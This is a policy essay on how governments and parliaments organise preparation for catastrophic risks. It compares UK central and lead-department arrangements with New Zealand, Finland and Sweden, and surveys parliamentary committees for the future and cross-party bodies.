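In practice, responsibility is less clearly divided. According to the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update*, the Cabinet Office drafts an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with help from the lead department. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office director responsible for emergencies, described the new arrangement to the Lords inquiry as "co-ownership". The Cabinet Office therefore now does much of the planning for disasters, but it is much less clear that it can make a department spend money on preventing them. Co-ownership also means that each can blame the other for a gap.

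Ministers and officials defend the model mainly on grounds of expertise. The Cabinet Office's 2025 plan rests on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest suitable level. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) of 16 July, the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, applied this principle to emergencies. She argued that a separate national emergency body would have to prepare for every kind of emergency without specialist knowledge of any of them. Hargreaves added that people would stop treating preparation as part of their ordinary work if it had a separate structure.

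Eagle supported her case with two examples. During Covid-19, central government told the Wirral, her own area, that 8,000 or 9,000 residents would have to shield at home. The true number was three or four times higher, and local organisers had a better idea of where those people were. In 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted shipping, the lead departments questioned their own industries and found supply weaknesses that few people had thought about, such as in the carbon dioxide that food companies use.

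These are good reasons to keep local and specialist knowledge in the system, but both examples come from emergencies that had already begun. They don't address Hallett's complaint that nobody had the authority to make ministries prepare together beforehand.

The government has tried to make lead departments easier to hold to account. They will have to explain in their annual reports how they manage their risks. The government also promised to set common expectations for them by the end of 2025. The Cabinet Office published these almost a year late, on 26 November 2026, as the *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026). The 79-page document covers what a lead department should do, other ministries' duties to it and the Cabinet Office's role. Departments are expected to use it partly to assess themselves. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff in the Cabinet Office who supports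 the model, had warned the Lords inquiry in July that departments must not "mark their own homework". The Cabinet Office also plans to have panels of outside experts examine preparations for the worst risks, and ran a pilot in December 2025.

### A unit at the centre

The British unit is the COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers and officials meet in an emergency. The Cabinet Office formed it in 2025 by merging the COBR Unit, which handled immediate crises, with the Resilience Directorate, which worked on longer-term preparation. It is meant to help the government agree collectively on how to prepare for, respond to and withstand the most serious risks.

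One advantage of a merged unit is that the people who run a response learn which plans fail. The danger is that crises can take up everyone's time. From mid-2025 to mid-2026 the government's central crisis machinery dealt with heatwaves, two terrorist attacks, three storms, the effects of a war in the Middle East, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. De Minckwitz called resilience the "poor relation" of crisis response. The Cabinet Office had originally set up a separate Resilience Directorate to take a more strategic view, according to Civil Service World's *Government to create new head of resilience role*. Nothing published so far shows whether long-term work has suffered from the merger.

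A central unit has influence but very little formal power. McGuinness told the Lords inquiry that he had only three powers as deputy national security adviser. He could call a meeting that people had to attend, talk to the Treasury and "mess with their money", and get the prime minister to reprimand a secretary of state. The last two depend on somebody else's authority. For catastrophic risks, the Cabinet Office and the lead departments now also jointly chair boards that examine the plans for each sector and refer unresolved problems to ministers.

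The directorate could call a meeting about the DNA rule, and the science ministry would have to attend but wouldn't have to agree. If it refused, the directorate's officials would need the Treasury or the prime minister to press the science secretary. They can ask for that kind of help only so often, and the next storm would probably take priority over a rule against something that has never happened.

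New Zealand gives the centre of government a more prominent role. The chief executive of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet chairs the Officials' Committee for Domestic and External Security Coordination (ODESC), which brings together the heads of the ministries and agencies concerned with a particular threat. The committee is based on cabinet decisions rather than a statute, and the department provides its staff. ODESC advises ministers and coordinates the agencies, but each agency keeps its own legal powers and budget.

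In New Zealand, a 2002 Act lets the officials in charge of an emergency response order evacuations, close roads and requisition property once a minister declares a national emergency. The National Emergency Management Agency supports this work. The McGuinness Institute (2025), a think tank, describes the agency as autonomous, with its own chief executive, although a larger department hosts it. The prime minister's department was the host, but the government arranged to transfer the agency to the Department of Internal Affairs from 25 September 2025.

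New Zealand was moving its emergency agency away from the prime minister in the same year that Britain merged its two teams in the Cabinet Office. The two governments have similar constitutions but drew opposite conclusions about how close such a body should be to the prime minister, and there is no good evidence yet on which was right. New Zealand's arrangement looks strong for responding to an engineered pandemic, because the head of the prime minister's department can call all the relevant chief executives to one meeting. It looks ordinary before an outbreak, since the emergency powers would be no use for regulating DNA companies in a normal year.

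### A committee of ministers, and one of officials

Ministers can settle questions that officials cannot. Neville-Jones designed Britain's National Security Council, which was set up in 2010 and is chaired by the prime minister, to stop lead departments from acting alone. Every ministry with an interest in a question would discuss it before the lead department's minister had made up his mind. She thinks the council has been an improvement, though an imperfect one.

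A committee is also easy to abandon. The government disbanded the council's sub-committee on threats, hazards and resilience in July 2019, about six months before Covid-19 reached Britain. Ministers announced a new sub-committee on resilience in a January 2023 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). After a change of government, the Cabinet Office reported in July 2025 that ministers had "re-established" a single committee, the National Security Council (Resilience).

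This comes close to the ministerial half of Hallett's proposal. The main difference is that she asked for the prime minister or their deputy to chair the committee, but in 2025 the job went to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister who has no large ministry to run and usually works from the Cabinet Office. A year later Eagle said that a different minister, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, convened the resilience meetings. No law requires the committee to exist, so the arrangement could easily change again under Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by December 2026.

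De Minckwitz wanted to build on this structure by giving each department a minister with resilience in their portfolio and having them all meet twice a year. He thought that getting the Treasury to attend would alone justify the effort. McGuinness disagreed, saying that it was hard enough to make the National Security Council's existing structure work and that extra groups tend to look fine on an organisation chart but go unused. Hallett's wish for fewer bodies also supports McGuinness's view.

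Such a committee would give the DNA rule its best chance so far. The home secretary could make the case for it, the science secretary could object, the Treasury could offer to cover some of the companies' costs, and the committee's decision would bind all three. But somebody has to put the rule on the agenda, and a chair who is busy or junior to the objecting minister can let it be put off until the next meeting, in which case the proposal would stall without anyone having refused it.

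Finland has had a version of the officials' group since 2013, when a government decree set up its Security Committee. The committee has about twenty members, including the permanent secretaries of the ministries (their most senior officials) and leaders of the armed forces, the police, the border guard, customs and the agency that manages emergency stockpiles. The permanent secretary of the Ministry of Defence chairs it, and a small secretariat in that ministry supports it.

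The committee helps the government prepare for threats of every kind, monitors the ministries' progress and drafts the *Security Strategy for Society*, which divides the work among them. It cannot move a ministry's money or give orders, and it does not take command in a crisis. Its formal powers are therefore no greater than those of the British centre.

The committee is strong partly because its members run the ministries and can carry out whatever they agree on. Finnish law also obliges public authorities to prepare for emergencies, which gives the committee definite duties to follow up. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 places its main preparation duties on local bodies, such as councils and emergency services, rather than on ministries. Eagle noted that Finland has a long border with Russia and a long habit of military and civilian cooperation. A country that copied the committee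 without that habit or the legal duty might get little from it. Even in Finland, a new obligation on DNA companies would need the support of ministers and parliament. The permanent secretaries could agree on a design, but they could not make a reluctant minister propose it.

### One person for everything

The National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), which the House of Lords published on 16 November, recommended that one member of the Cabinet should have resilience as their only job, with the help of a chief resilience officer who would rank as a permanent secretary. The committee also wants the prime minister to make the annual resilience statement to parliament, which the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster gave in 2025.

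The National Resilience Committee counted dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected to the others. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the summary that accompanied its report, the committee blames fragmented leadership for the failure to turn national plans into consistent action.

Permanent secretaries run the ministries, so an officer of the same grade could challenge them as an equal. The officer would also be a permanent official and could stay on after a change of government. Britain already has a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, a role the government announced in 2022 to provide leadership and coordination, but the lead departments are still responsible for the risks.

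Other reformers have asked for a chief risk officer, who would check how well others manage their risks but, unlike a resilience officer, would not help run the preparations. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness gave the example of a novel pathogen. Someone outside the department responsible for the risk, with enough power to be taken seriously, would oversee that department's work, and independent experts would examine both. The witness expected this to make the precautions more likely to be funded and carried out. The UK Government had earlier put off a Lords committee's request for such an officer, saying it would consider the idea as part of wider reforms.

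Eagle had rejected the idea of a minister responsible only for resilience in July, four months before the Lords reported. She argued that such a post makes little sense if risks are becoming more connected. Her own post spanned the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, so she dealt with terrorism and organised crime as well as resilience.

This is a fair point for an engineered pandemic, because the minister who oversees pandemic preparations would also know about the people who might start one. But such a broad job also limits the time she can give to any single danger. Eagle also chaired a taskforce on threats to democracy, and she had been in the job for only a month when she gave evidence. De Minckwitz's main condition for a named minister was that the minister have enough time to answer properly for resilience.

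McGuinness made the more basic objection that Britain already had a minister for resilience, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. How much that minister achieved depended on how much authority the prime minister gave them and how much they cared about the subject. He said junior ministers cannot shift the government without senior backing. Neville-Jones agreed that the job needs a senior minister, and thought the choice of person mattered more than the design of the post. Her example was Oliver Letwin, who she said "really made things function".

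The Lords committee's proposal for a Cabinet minister meets only part of this objection, because other ministries would still hold the money and the legal powers. A resilience secretary who wanted the DNA rule would have to persuade the science secretary, just as the home secretary would under the lead-department model. If the science secretary refused and the prime minister didn't intervene, the rule would still stall. But parliament would know to question the resilience secretary about it, and that minister would have no achievements in other areas to point to.

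The post would also be easy to abolish, as happened in Sweden. In October 2014 Stefan Löfven, the new prime minister, appointed Kristina Persson as minister for strategic development and Nordic cooperation, and the press soon called her the minister for the future. She was based in the prime minister's office and had no ministry of her own. She worked mainly by setting up groups of outsiders and government colleagues to study the future of work, the shift to a greener economy and global cooperation.

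Löfven dropped Persson from the government in a reshuffle in May 2016, after less than twenty months. The foreign minister took over Nordic cooperation, and nobody replaced Persson as minister for strategic development. Her job was to think about the future and didn't include preparing for emergencies, so the Swedish case is weak evidence of how well a resilience minister would do the work. But it shows how quickly such a post can disappear when it has no budget, no legal duties and no ministry that depends on it. Britain's Lords committee has asked for a senior official alongside the minister, which might help the work survive a reshuffle. However, a prime minister can usually reorganise officials too, unless parliament has put their duties into law.

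## Designing a parliamentary committee for the future

Finland's parliament has had a committee for the future since 1993, through eight general elections, while Sweden's minister for the future lasted less than twenty months. Such a committee is made up of elected members who consider long-term questions across all policy areas. It cannot give orders to ministries, but a prime minister cannot end it with a reshuffle. About a dozen other parliaments have set up similar bodies, and between them they have changed almost every part of the Finnish design.

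### How Finland got its committee

Two members of parliament from Helsinki University of Technology did the most to bring about the committee. Martti Tiuri, a professor and member of the conservative National Coalition, chaired an association of researchers and MPs. He complained that parliament's hectic pace left members too little time to follow science. Eero Paloheimo, a Green, said he had become an MP mainly to curb short-termism in legislative politics.

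Between 1987 and 1992 Paloheimo collected the signatures of 167 of the 200 members for his motion to amend the constitution so that every government would have to report to parliament on long-term challenges. Koskimaa and Raunio (2023), in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, call this a record for a motion by an individual member. Parliament's senior officials and several leading politicians opposed the plan for a future unit. They said that the existing committees could look ahead themselves, that a new body would add nothing to the basic work of passing laws, and that a remit covering every field could get in the way of the other committees.

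The timing helped Paloheimo. The collapse of the Soviet Union had pushed Finland's export economy into its worst recession, and Finland was applying to join the European Union, so members had new reasons to think about the country's future.

The Constitutional Law Committee advised parliament to reject the motion. Members instead passed the proposed constitutional clause as a resolution, a weaker instrument. The government issued its first report on the future in 1993, and parliament set up a temporary committee to write the reply. Members re-created the committee after the elections of 1995 and 1999. In 2000 a large cross-party majority made it permanent, again against the advice of the Constitutional Law Committee and senior officials.

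Tiuri and Paloheimo had chosen their method carefully. A government report could not lead to a vote of confidence, and replying to it took no business away from any other committee, so few people had much to lose. But the method also left the new committee with little direct say over legislation.

### What the Finnish committee does

The committee has 17 members, the usual number for a Finnish parliamentary committee, and the parties hold seats in proportion to their strength in parliament. It meets twice a week when parliament is sitting. The prime minister is its counterpart in the cabinet, as the health minister would be for a health committee. Its main formal duty is still to write parliament's reply to the government's report on the future.

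Finland's Committee for the Future spends most of its effort on projects that its members choose. It does not examine bills, but it can send opinions to other committees, including one on the budget to the finance committee. After each election, it spends several months asking researchers and organisations what they think matters, then picks its themes and commissions studies. In the 2015–2019 term, 1,105 people and organisations gave it evidence, according to the Parliament of Finland (2022). Its themes have included gene technology, developments in Russia and the future of ageing, and in 2025 it published a study of humanoid robots up to the 2040s.

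As Covid-19 spread, the committee commissioned a study of earlier international foresight reports. Nine of the 20 reports that the researchers examined closely had raised the possibility of a pandemic. The committee concluded that the real difficulty was using foresight. Hallett later made much the same complaint about Britain's risk assessment and the plans that should have followed from it.

The committee is not among the most sought-after when members divide up committee seats after an election, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2013 guide from the network of European bodies that advise parliaments on technology.

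### How the idea spread, and why the counts differ

Chile's Senate set up a committee for the future in 2012, and Brazil's followed in 2013 after a proposal by a senator whom the Chilean committee had inspired. By 2023 Koskimaa and Raunio had counted ten bodies: committees in Austria, Brazil, Chile, Finland, Iceland, Lithuania, the Philippines and Uruguay, and research centres attached to the parliaments of Estonia and South Korea. Aceituno (2025) reported "at least 14" in *Parliamentary Committees for the Future*, an article for the United Nations University.

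Most of the difference comes from the rules for inclusion. Koskimaa and Raunio counted only bodies in national parliaments that involve members directly and have a specific remit for long-term challenges. They left out committees on sustainable development, units that assess new technologies, research services, regional parliaments and informal groups of members. Aceituno's table lists 13 bodies as active: the same ten, plus the Scottish Parliament's Futures Forum, an informal cross-party group at Westminster, and a committee in Paraguay. Koskimaa and Raunio's rules exclude the first two. Paraguay's lower house created its committee only in March 2022, when Koskimaa and Raunio had nearly finished their interviews.

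Many more parliaments count under a looser test. When the Finnish committee wanted to meet its counterparts, Finland's foreign ministry looked at some 80 countries and found futures work of some kind in 43 parliaments. The committee invited 15 of them. Seven had a committee for the future in the full sense, and eight had a close equivalent under another name, such as Canada's industry committee. Poland's equivalent spends much of its time on telecommunications and digital government. Counts can also differ on which committee to include within a country. Koskimaa and Raunio counted one in Austria's upper house, but the Austrian guest at the Finnish meeting was the research committee of the lower house.

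That meeting, in Helsinki in October 2022, was the first World Summit of the Committees of the Future. The delegates agreed to hold one every October. Uruguay hosted the second in 2023, with 70 countries attending, but the third was not held until January 2025, in Santiago. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the global organisation of national parliaments. Its *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (2025), the Santiago summit's non-binding closing statement, urges parliaments to set up or strengthen such committees and to make governments report regularly on their long-term plans. It also invites Kenya and Morocco to propose hosting the next summit, which would bring the idea to Africa, where the Finnish survey had found no such committees.

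The table compares six of the committees.

| Committee, with starting year | Chamber | Members | Status | Work on bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1993 | Single chamber | 17 | Permanent since 2000 | None |
| Chile, 2012 | Senate | 5 | Permanent | Reviews them |
| Iceland, 2018 | Single chamber | 11 | Lasts for one parliamentary term | Gives opinions on request |
| Philippines, 2019 | Senate | 15 | Temporary | Drafts and reviews them |
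| Lithuania, 2020 | Single chamber | 19 | Written into parliament's statute | Drafts and reviews them |
| Uruguay, 2021 | Both chambers jointly | 15 | Created by law | Mainly writes reports |

Aceituno listed all six as active in July 2025.

### Permanent or temporary

A temporary committee is easier to create because sceptics can agree to a trial. Finland's trial lasted seven years. Iceland's committee began in the prime minister's office in 2018, because a parliamentary committee would have required a change in the law. The prime minister appointed 11 members of parliament, who liked the committee's informal and creative atmosphere. In 2021 parliament changed the law and took the committee over. It is still not a standing committee, so each new parliament has to decide whether to set it up again.

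Argentina's Senate created a Future Commission in mid-2019. Its first task was to study the future of work over the next 10 to 20 years, and it held some of the planned meetings. The government changed in December, and the commission closed without issuing its report. It had some working groups, but it had no government document to respond to, and nobody outside the commission needed its work. Finland's temporary committee had a government document to respond to from its first day.

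All of Uruguay's parties backed a 2017 act that provides for a committee for the future, an annual report on the future and a "Day of the Future" on the last Monday of September. A law can make a committee harder to forget, but the committee still needs members, and Uruguay's started work only in 2021.

A committee's permanent status is also less secure than it sounds. Finland's parliament confirms the committee's existence at the start of every term, when it approves its standing orders, and a determined majority could drop the committee then. A recurring duty that other people rely on probably protects such a committee better than permanent status does, so a founder who cannot get both should ask for the duty first.

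### Which chamber

Finland, Iceland and Lithuania have only one chamber, but countries with two have usually put their committee for the future in the upper house, as Chile, Brazil, the Philippines and Austria did. In the first three, senators serve twice as long as members of the lower house (eight years against four in Chile and Brazil, six against three in the Philippines), so they have somewhat more reason to care about a study that takes years to prove useful. All three senates are also powerful. Austria's upper house is much weaker than its lower house, so a committee there starts with very little influence.

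Uruguay avoided choosing between chambers by setting up a joint committee. Paraguay has tried each chamber in turn. The lower house's 2022 committee was formally a sub-committee of the information technology committee and had the same chair. It began work about a year before a general election and planned to use that time to urge the presidential candidates to take up its subjects. The Senate set up an advisory committee on science, technology, innovation and the future in late 2023, according to the IPU's *Proactive parliaments*.

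### Seats, parties and the chair

A committee of five, like Chile's, is easy to convene but cannot include a member from every party in a fragmented parliament. A larger one can, and its members can also come from more of the other committees. Lithuania lets members of parliament sit on the committee for the future in addition to an ordinary committee, which it otherwise allows only for the European affairs committee. In 2022 the committee's 19 members came from 14 other committees, all but those on legal and foreign affairs. This overlap gives a committee with a broad remit a member on most of the committees that discuss particular bills.

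Most parliaments share out committee seats in proportion to party strength. Suppose a parliament has 200 seats, split 80, 60, 40 and 20 among four parties, and its committee has 17. Each party's exact share is

party's seats in parliament × 17 ÷ 200

Under the largest-remainder method, each party first receives the whole number of seats in its share. Any remaining seats go to the parties with the largest fractions left over.

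| Party | Seats in parliament | Exact share | Whole seats | Fraction | Committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 6.8 | 6 | 0.8 | 7 |
| B | 60 | 5.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 |

The whole seats add up to 15, and the last two go to A and D. If A and C form the government, they hold 10 of the 17 seats. Voting together, they can choose the chair and every topic, and write every conclusion. A fair allocation of seats therefore reproduces the government's majority in the committee, and cross-party work has to come from something other than the allocation.

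Iceland guarantees the opposition at least five of the 11 seats. In the example, a committee of 11 would split 5, 3, 2 and 1, giving the government seven members and the opposition four. The Icelandic rule would move one seat to the opposition, making the balance six to five, as it was in Iceland in 2022. The government would keep its majority but could lose a vote if a single member were absent or unconvinced.

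More unusually, the posts of chair and deputy chair of Iceland's committee switch between the governing parties and the opposition every year. In 2022 the chair was Logi Einarsson, an opposition social democrat, and his deputy came from a governing party. Each side knows that the other will soon be in charge, which discourages both from using the committee against the other. But a chair who serves for one year may leave before a long study is published.

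Rules for the agenda can have a similar effect. If the 17-seat committee needed 12 votes to adopt a topic, the ten governing members would have to win over two opposition members. But any six members could then keep an awkward topic off the agenda. Parliament could instead let any six members add a topic. The seven opposition members could then force a study of something the government would rather ignore, though they might choose it mainly for that reason.

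Finland manages without such rules. In October 2022, the five governing parties held 11 of its committee's 17 seats, as well as the positions of chair and deputy chair. Koskimaa and Raunio still describe the committee as working along non-partisan lines. Government and opposition are used to cooperating in Finnish committees, and this one doesn't vote on bills, so there is less to gain from winning a vote. A parliament with a more combative tradition should probably write the rules down.

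Who chairs the committee can matter more than how it is designed. Senator Pia Cayetano, who founded the Philippine committee and was its first chair, was also senior vice-chair of the finance committee and handled the education and health budgets. The departments of education, health, and science and technology all set up futures offices on her initiative. A chair without influence over the budget would have found that much harder, and it is far from certain that a successor would have the same interest or a similar finance role.

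### Choosing the topics

The Parliament of Finland's web page *Committee for the Future* calls the committee's power to set its own agenda one of the pillars of its strength. This freedom is valuable when no ministry is responsible for a danger, because members can take it up without waiting for a minister to refer it to them.

The freedom creates a dilemma, which Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) describe in *Encouraging a longer time horizon* after interviewing members and officials of the Finnish parliament. If the committee takes on divisive subjects such as immigration or climate change, it will get more media attention, but its members may split into government and opposition, as they do elsewhere. If it keeps to safe subjects, its members can go on cooperating, but it may become "a harmless, hardly noticed organ".

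Other parliaments assign their committees more work. Lithuania's statute lists eight areas of activity for its committee, including the country's long-term vision, technological progress, migration and the modernisation of the state. In Paraguay, the Senate's committee received 28 bills and government policies to review in the 2023–24 session and gave opinions on nine. It also looked into data protection, cryptocurrencies and public transport. When work is referred to a committee, somebody is waiting for the answer. But referrals also fill the committee's calendar with whatever the government or other members propose that year, so EPTA's guide advised the Finnish committee against routinely accepting legal matters.

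Neither arrangement makes it likely that a committee will study the worst risks. The committees at the first summit proposed dozens of subjects for later ones, including food, water, the future of work, artificial intelligence, disease outbreaks and the future of democracy. None proposed nuclear war, engineered pathogens or human extinction. This is not surprising, since the members are elected politicians choosing subjects that their voters would recognise. A parliament that wants its committee to cover catastrophic risks should say so in the remit. The remit could, for example, require the committee to respond to every new edition of the national risk assessment and to hold one inquiry each term into a danger that the assessment leaves out, while leaving members free to choose the rest of their work.

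### Power over bills

Chile's committee works on legislation as well as reports. It played a key role in the 2018 law that created a ministry of science, and made sure the law also provided for a council to present long-term national strategies and a body to coordinate the ministries. In early 2025 it was reviewing a bill to create an independent Agency for Strategic Futures.

Lithuania's committee can draft laws and lead on bills, as it did with one on official statistics and data. It can also make recommendations, and ministries must report what they have done about them. In May 2022 the committee adopted a resolution on energy independence that set specific measures for the ministries of energy, environment and finance. The energy ministry replied with a plan to make public buildings more energy-efficient by 2030, which is still being monitored. A duty to report back is weaker than a duty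 to obey, since a ministry can comply by explaining why it has done little. But it produces a written answer that members can use against the minister later, and it gives other committees no reason to feel that their powers have been taken.

Handling bills can divert a committee from long-term issues to current ones. The Philippine committee, for example, held hearings on a bill for walkways and cycle lanes, which passed the Senate in September 2022. Any transport committee could have handled that bill.

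Koskimaa and Raunio argue that a strong political role shortens the life of these bodies, because the more power a committee has, the more it threatens party leaders and other committees, who can abolish it. Their main evidence comes from Israel and Hungary, where commissioners with power to delay legislation lost their posts or most of their authority within a few years. The warning is worth heeding, but it rests on a handful of cases, and the Israeli and Hungarian bodies were individual commissioners rather than committees of members. Chile's committee has survived since 2012 while working on legislation. Together, the cases suggest more narrowly that members will tolerate a committee with its own bills far longer than a body that can delay members' bills.

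The political theorist Simon Caney would go much further and have the committee scrutinise every policy initiative that comes before parliament. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, present this as a way to strengthen the Finnish model. But a legislature typically takes hundreds of decisions a year. Seventeen members with a small staff could review each one only briefly, and doing so would antagonise every other committee.

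### Staff, or a research centre instead

The Finnish committee has a staff of four, which is normal for a committee in Finland's parliament but small compared with the specialist units that assess technology for some other parliaments. It compensates by paying outside researchers from its own modest budget. Lithuania's committee had seven staff in 2022, including four advisers.

Estonia and South Korea put the research first. Estonia's government wanted to host a foresight institute itself, but a few enthusiastic members of parliament secured it for the legislature, where the Foresight Centre opened in 2017. The centre studies three or four subjects a year. One was the future of long-term care, for which it projected the burden as far as 2070. Each subject has a steering group of members of parliament and senior policymakers that meets four or five times a year.

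About a third of Estonia's members of parliament take part through these groups, though only about a tenth take an active interest in the centre's work. Finland's committee seats 17 of the parliament's 200 members, or 8.5%. Estonia therefore reaches a larger share of its parliament but involves them far less than Finland, where committee members attend two meetings a week for up to four years.

Two successive Speakers of South Korea's National Assembly called for a committee for the future, but other members and the finance ministry opposed it. The assembly got a research centre instead, the National Assembly Futures Institute, which began work in 2018. Its staff are all senior researchers. The Speaker has a say in who runs it, what it studies and how much it spends. Parliamentary committees can ask for its findings, but it has no formal right to send them any.

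Permanent researchers can build up models and data that a committee would lose at the next election. But they cannot question a minister, table a motion or bargain with a party leader, and members of parliament may feel no responsibility for a report they had no part in. A parliament can have both a committee and permanent researchers. At the Helsinki summit, Estonia's economic affairs committee presented jointly with the Foresight Centre.

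### Letting the public in

Finnish parliamentary committees normally meet in private, so that members can think aloud and change their minds. The committee for the future opens some of its hearings to the public and broadcasts them online. In 2013 it used a website to collect citizens' ideas for a law on off-road traffic. It has also run an open writing competition on "black swans", surprises that would significantly change the future.

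Uruguay's committee meets monthly with a permanent advisory group of universities, think tanks and other organisations. Chile's committee holds an annual Congress of the Future with the government and the country's academy of sciences. Paraguay's lower-house committee began with a public hearing that included school student councils, businesses, universities and ministries.

These methods serve different purposes. Uruguay's advisory group brings in expertise, the Finnish competition was meant to find ideas that experts had missed, and Chile's congress is largely meant to interest the public. A committee can't use any of them to learn what the population as a whole thinks, because participants choose to take part. A consultation on off-road traffic, for instance, will probably attract snowmobile owners. EPTA's guide adds that hearing citizens systematically takes a lot of resources, which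 a staff of four doesn't have.

How much of a hearing is public also has to depend on the subject. A hearing on pensions can be entirely public, but for engineered pathogens, members might need a private session on how an attack could happen and a public one on what hospitals should prepare for.

### The case against a separate committee

The German parliament, the Bundestag, has twice considered and rejected a full committee for the future. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, the existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them in their own fields. Finnish officials had made much the same objection in the early 1990s. Finland answered it by giving its committee no bills, which left the committee without most of the power that a committee normally has.

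A separate committee may also give other legislators, such as members of the transport or health committee, an excuse to neglect the long term because another committee is now responsible for it.

One alternative, which Koskimaa and Raunio take from work by Boston and others in New Zealand, is to require every government bill to include an assessment of its possible long-term effects. Another is for each existing committee to spend part of its year on scenarios for its own field. Both would reach the members who amend legislation, without creating a new body that could be abolished.

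Checking every bill covers only what the government proposes to do. A bill on hospital funding might prompt a question about pandemics, but no ordinary bill concerns a supereruption or several years of failed harvests. Similarly, if the science ministry blocks the rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA, no bill reaches parliament and there is nothing to assess. The ministry behind a bill would presumably also write the assessment, and would be tempted to be lenient, as departments are when they score their own risks. Scenario work in each committee avoids these two problems, but it misses dangers that no single committee covers, just as lead departments miss dangers that no single ministry covers.

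A parliament can use both approaches. Ordinary committees can check the long-term effects of the bills they review, and a committee for the future can examine subjects that no bill covers.

Members who cannot get a committee can start with an informal group, like the one at Westminster. Kenya's senators have a Futures Caucus, and the Parliament of Kenya's *Senate Futures Caucus Retreat Charts Path for Kenya's Long-Term Legislative Vision* describes its first retreat on strategic foresight. Such a group needs no permission to form, but ministers do not have to answer it. It can still help prepare for a formal committee. Members of the Finnish association that Tiuri chaired, which dates from 1970, were discussing a foresight body for parliament in the 1980s, before Paloheimo tabled his motion.

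## Securing agreement between parties

Finland's committee for the future has survived eight elections because parties on both sides of parliament wanted to keep it. Long-term programmes need the same kind of support. Suppose a government begins a twenty-year programme to protect the electricity grid. With a general election every four years, the programme has to get through five of them. If each election has a one-in-three chance of changing the government, and each new government has an even chance of cancelling the programme, the chance that it lasts the full twenty years is

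(1 − 1/3 × 1/2)⁵ ≈ 40%

If the opposition helps design the programme and this cuts the chance of cancellation to one in ten, the figure rises to 84%. The inputs are invented, but companies have to make similar guesses about whether a policy will last. A firm that sells synthetic DNA has little reason to invest in screening its orders if it expects the next government to drop the screening rule.

The opposition can dislike the programme as long as it prefers continuing it to cancelling it. But agreement between parties doesn't stop a government from neglecting its own work. In 2019, for example, British ministers disbanded their sub-committee on threats and hazards without any change of ruling party.

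Legislators have tried to reach this kind of agreement through informal groups, temporary committees, mixed commissions and standing talks between the parties. The table compares an example of each.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Secret information | Staff | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations (UK) | About 100 MPs and peers in 2021 | Its members choose | No right to see it | One or two, on outside money | Ministers can ignore it |
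| National Resilience Committee (UK) | 12 peers | One inquiry, on terms set by the House of Lords | No right to see it, but can meet officials in private | 3 | The government replies after the committee has ended |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission (US) | 4 legislators, 4 executive officials, 6 outsiders | An act of Congress | Serving officials sat as members | Agency officials on loan, and contractors | Members put its draft laws into the annual defence bill |
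| Defence Commission (Sweden) | 11, from all 8 parties in parliament | Instructions from the defence minister | Experts from the armed forces and ministries advise it | 6 | The government prepares a multi-year defence bill |

### Informal groups

An all-party parliamentary group is a voluntary association of British MPs and peers who share an interest. It can hold meetings and publish reports, but it has no official status within Parliament, as Parallel Parliament's *Intergenerational Inquiry APPG* notes. The group for Future Generations began in 2017 to counter political short-termism. This account of its later history relies mainly on *APPG for Future Generations*, a review by a former organiser, Sam, posted in December 2025.

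Sam and a colleague took over the secretariat, the small office that runs the group, with about £30,000. Membership grew from 23 in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, but the staff never grew much beyond two full-time posts. By 2023 one person was doing the work. When a family emergency called her away in early 2024, the group had no steady funding to hire cover, and it lost its registration that March. It registered again in 2025 and resumed events in November, with new officers. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which the staff had interviewed senior decision-makers, was still unpublished.

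Sam says the group's successes include a House of Lords committee on risk, confirmed in 2020, and a cross-party foresight group in Ukraine's parliament. As an organiser, Sam is assessing their own work, and other people also pressed for the Lords committee. But the review is unusually frank. Five years on, Sam judged that changes to how Britain handles extreme risks had been "incremental, although not transformative", and thought narrower requests about particular dangers might have achieved more.

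Parliament doesn't pay for the secretariats of all-party parliamentary groups, so charities, universities and companies often do. Groups may not accept a secretariat from a foreign government, according to Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2026), which reproduces a written answer from May on the subject. Groups also make a due-diligence statement about who pays the staff and how any organisation behind them is funded. In one such statement, the think tank Policy Connect (2026) reported support from around 100 organisations in industry, academia and the charity sector, and said it publishes their names and the band each contribution falls into.

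Disclosure shows who funds a group, but staff can also influence what it works on. The Future Generations group worked on risk management, pandemics and long-term decision-making under Sam, then turned towards Ukraine and scenario planning under a successor with a background in defence. Sam said both agendas followed members' interests, but also worried that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had for a while been funding work they hadn't intended to support.

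### Temporary inquiry committees

The House of Lords appointed its National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026 and gave it until 30 November to report, according to evidence from the Hazards Forum (2026). At the end, its twelve members included Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat peers. The chair, Coussins, is a crossbencher, meaning she belongs to no party group.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee called for written evidence in March. At its opening session, members questioned the National Audit Office, a trainer from the government's resilience academy and a local councillor. They also heard from Nordic ambassadors, whose evidence Lord Farmer, a member, cited in the Lords in April (Parallel Parliament's *Civil Preparedness for War Debate* (2026)). By 16 July, when the security minister appeared, the committee had reached its twentieth public session. Its timetable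 then set aside three private meetings in October, and members agreed the report on the 29th.

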